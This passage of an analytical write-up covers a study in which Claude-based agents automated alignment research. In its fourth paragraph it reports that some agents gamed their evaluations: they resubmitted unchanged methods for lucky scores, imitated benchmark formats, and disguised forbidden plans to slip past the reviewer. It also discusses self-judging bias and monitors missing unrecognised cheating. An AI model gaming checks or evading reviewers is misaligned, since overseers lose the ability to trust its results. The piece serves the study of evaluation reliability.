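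Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the Petri conversations and judged them. The target models came from other model families, but a Claude model had designed their training and could have pushed them towards habits that another Claude model would rate highly. The study limited this risk by forbidding the agents to train targets on text from Claude. Using a judge from another company and having people grade a sample of the conversations would test for this bias directly.

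More progress on the benchmarks didn't always make the audited behaviour safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For hidden instructions, the middle and top methods scored 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, too few to show whether the benefits had stopped or only slowed.

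In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on Petri alignment, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer a held-out check. Any preference for Claude models would probably affect both scores alike, but comparing them wouldn't reveal a fault that all the Claude models shared.

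Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model confirmed the suspected cases in the final review. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that this monitoring caught, so it would exclude any form that Claude doesn't recognise as cheating.

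*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks are less at risk because success is measured by benchmarks chosen in advance. This is a fair defence for failures that people already know how to measure, but nobody has a benchmark for an undiscovered failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to improve in that case.
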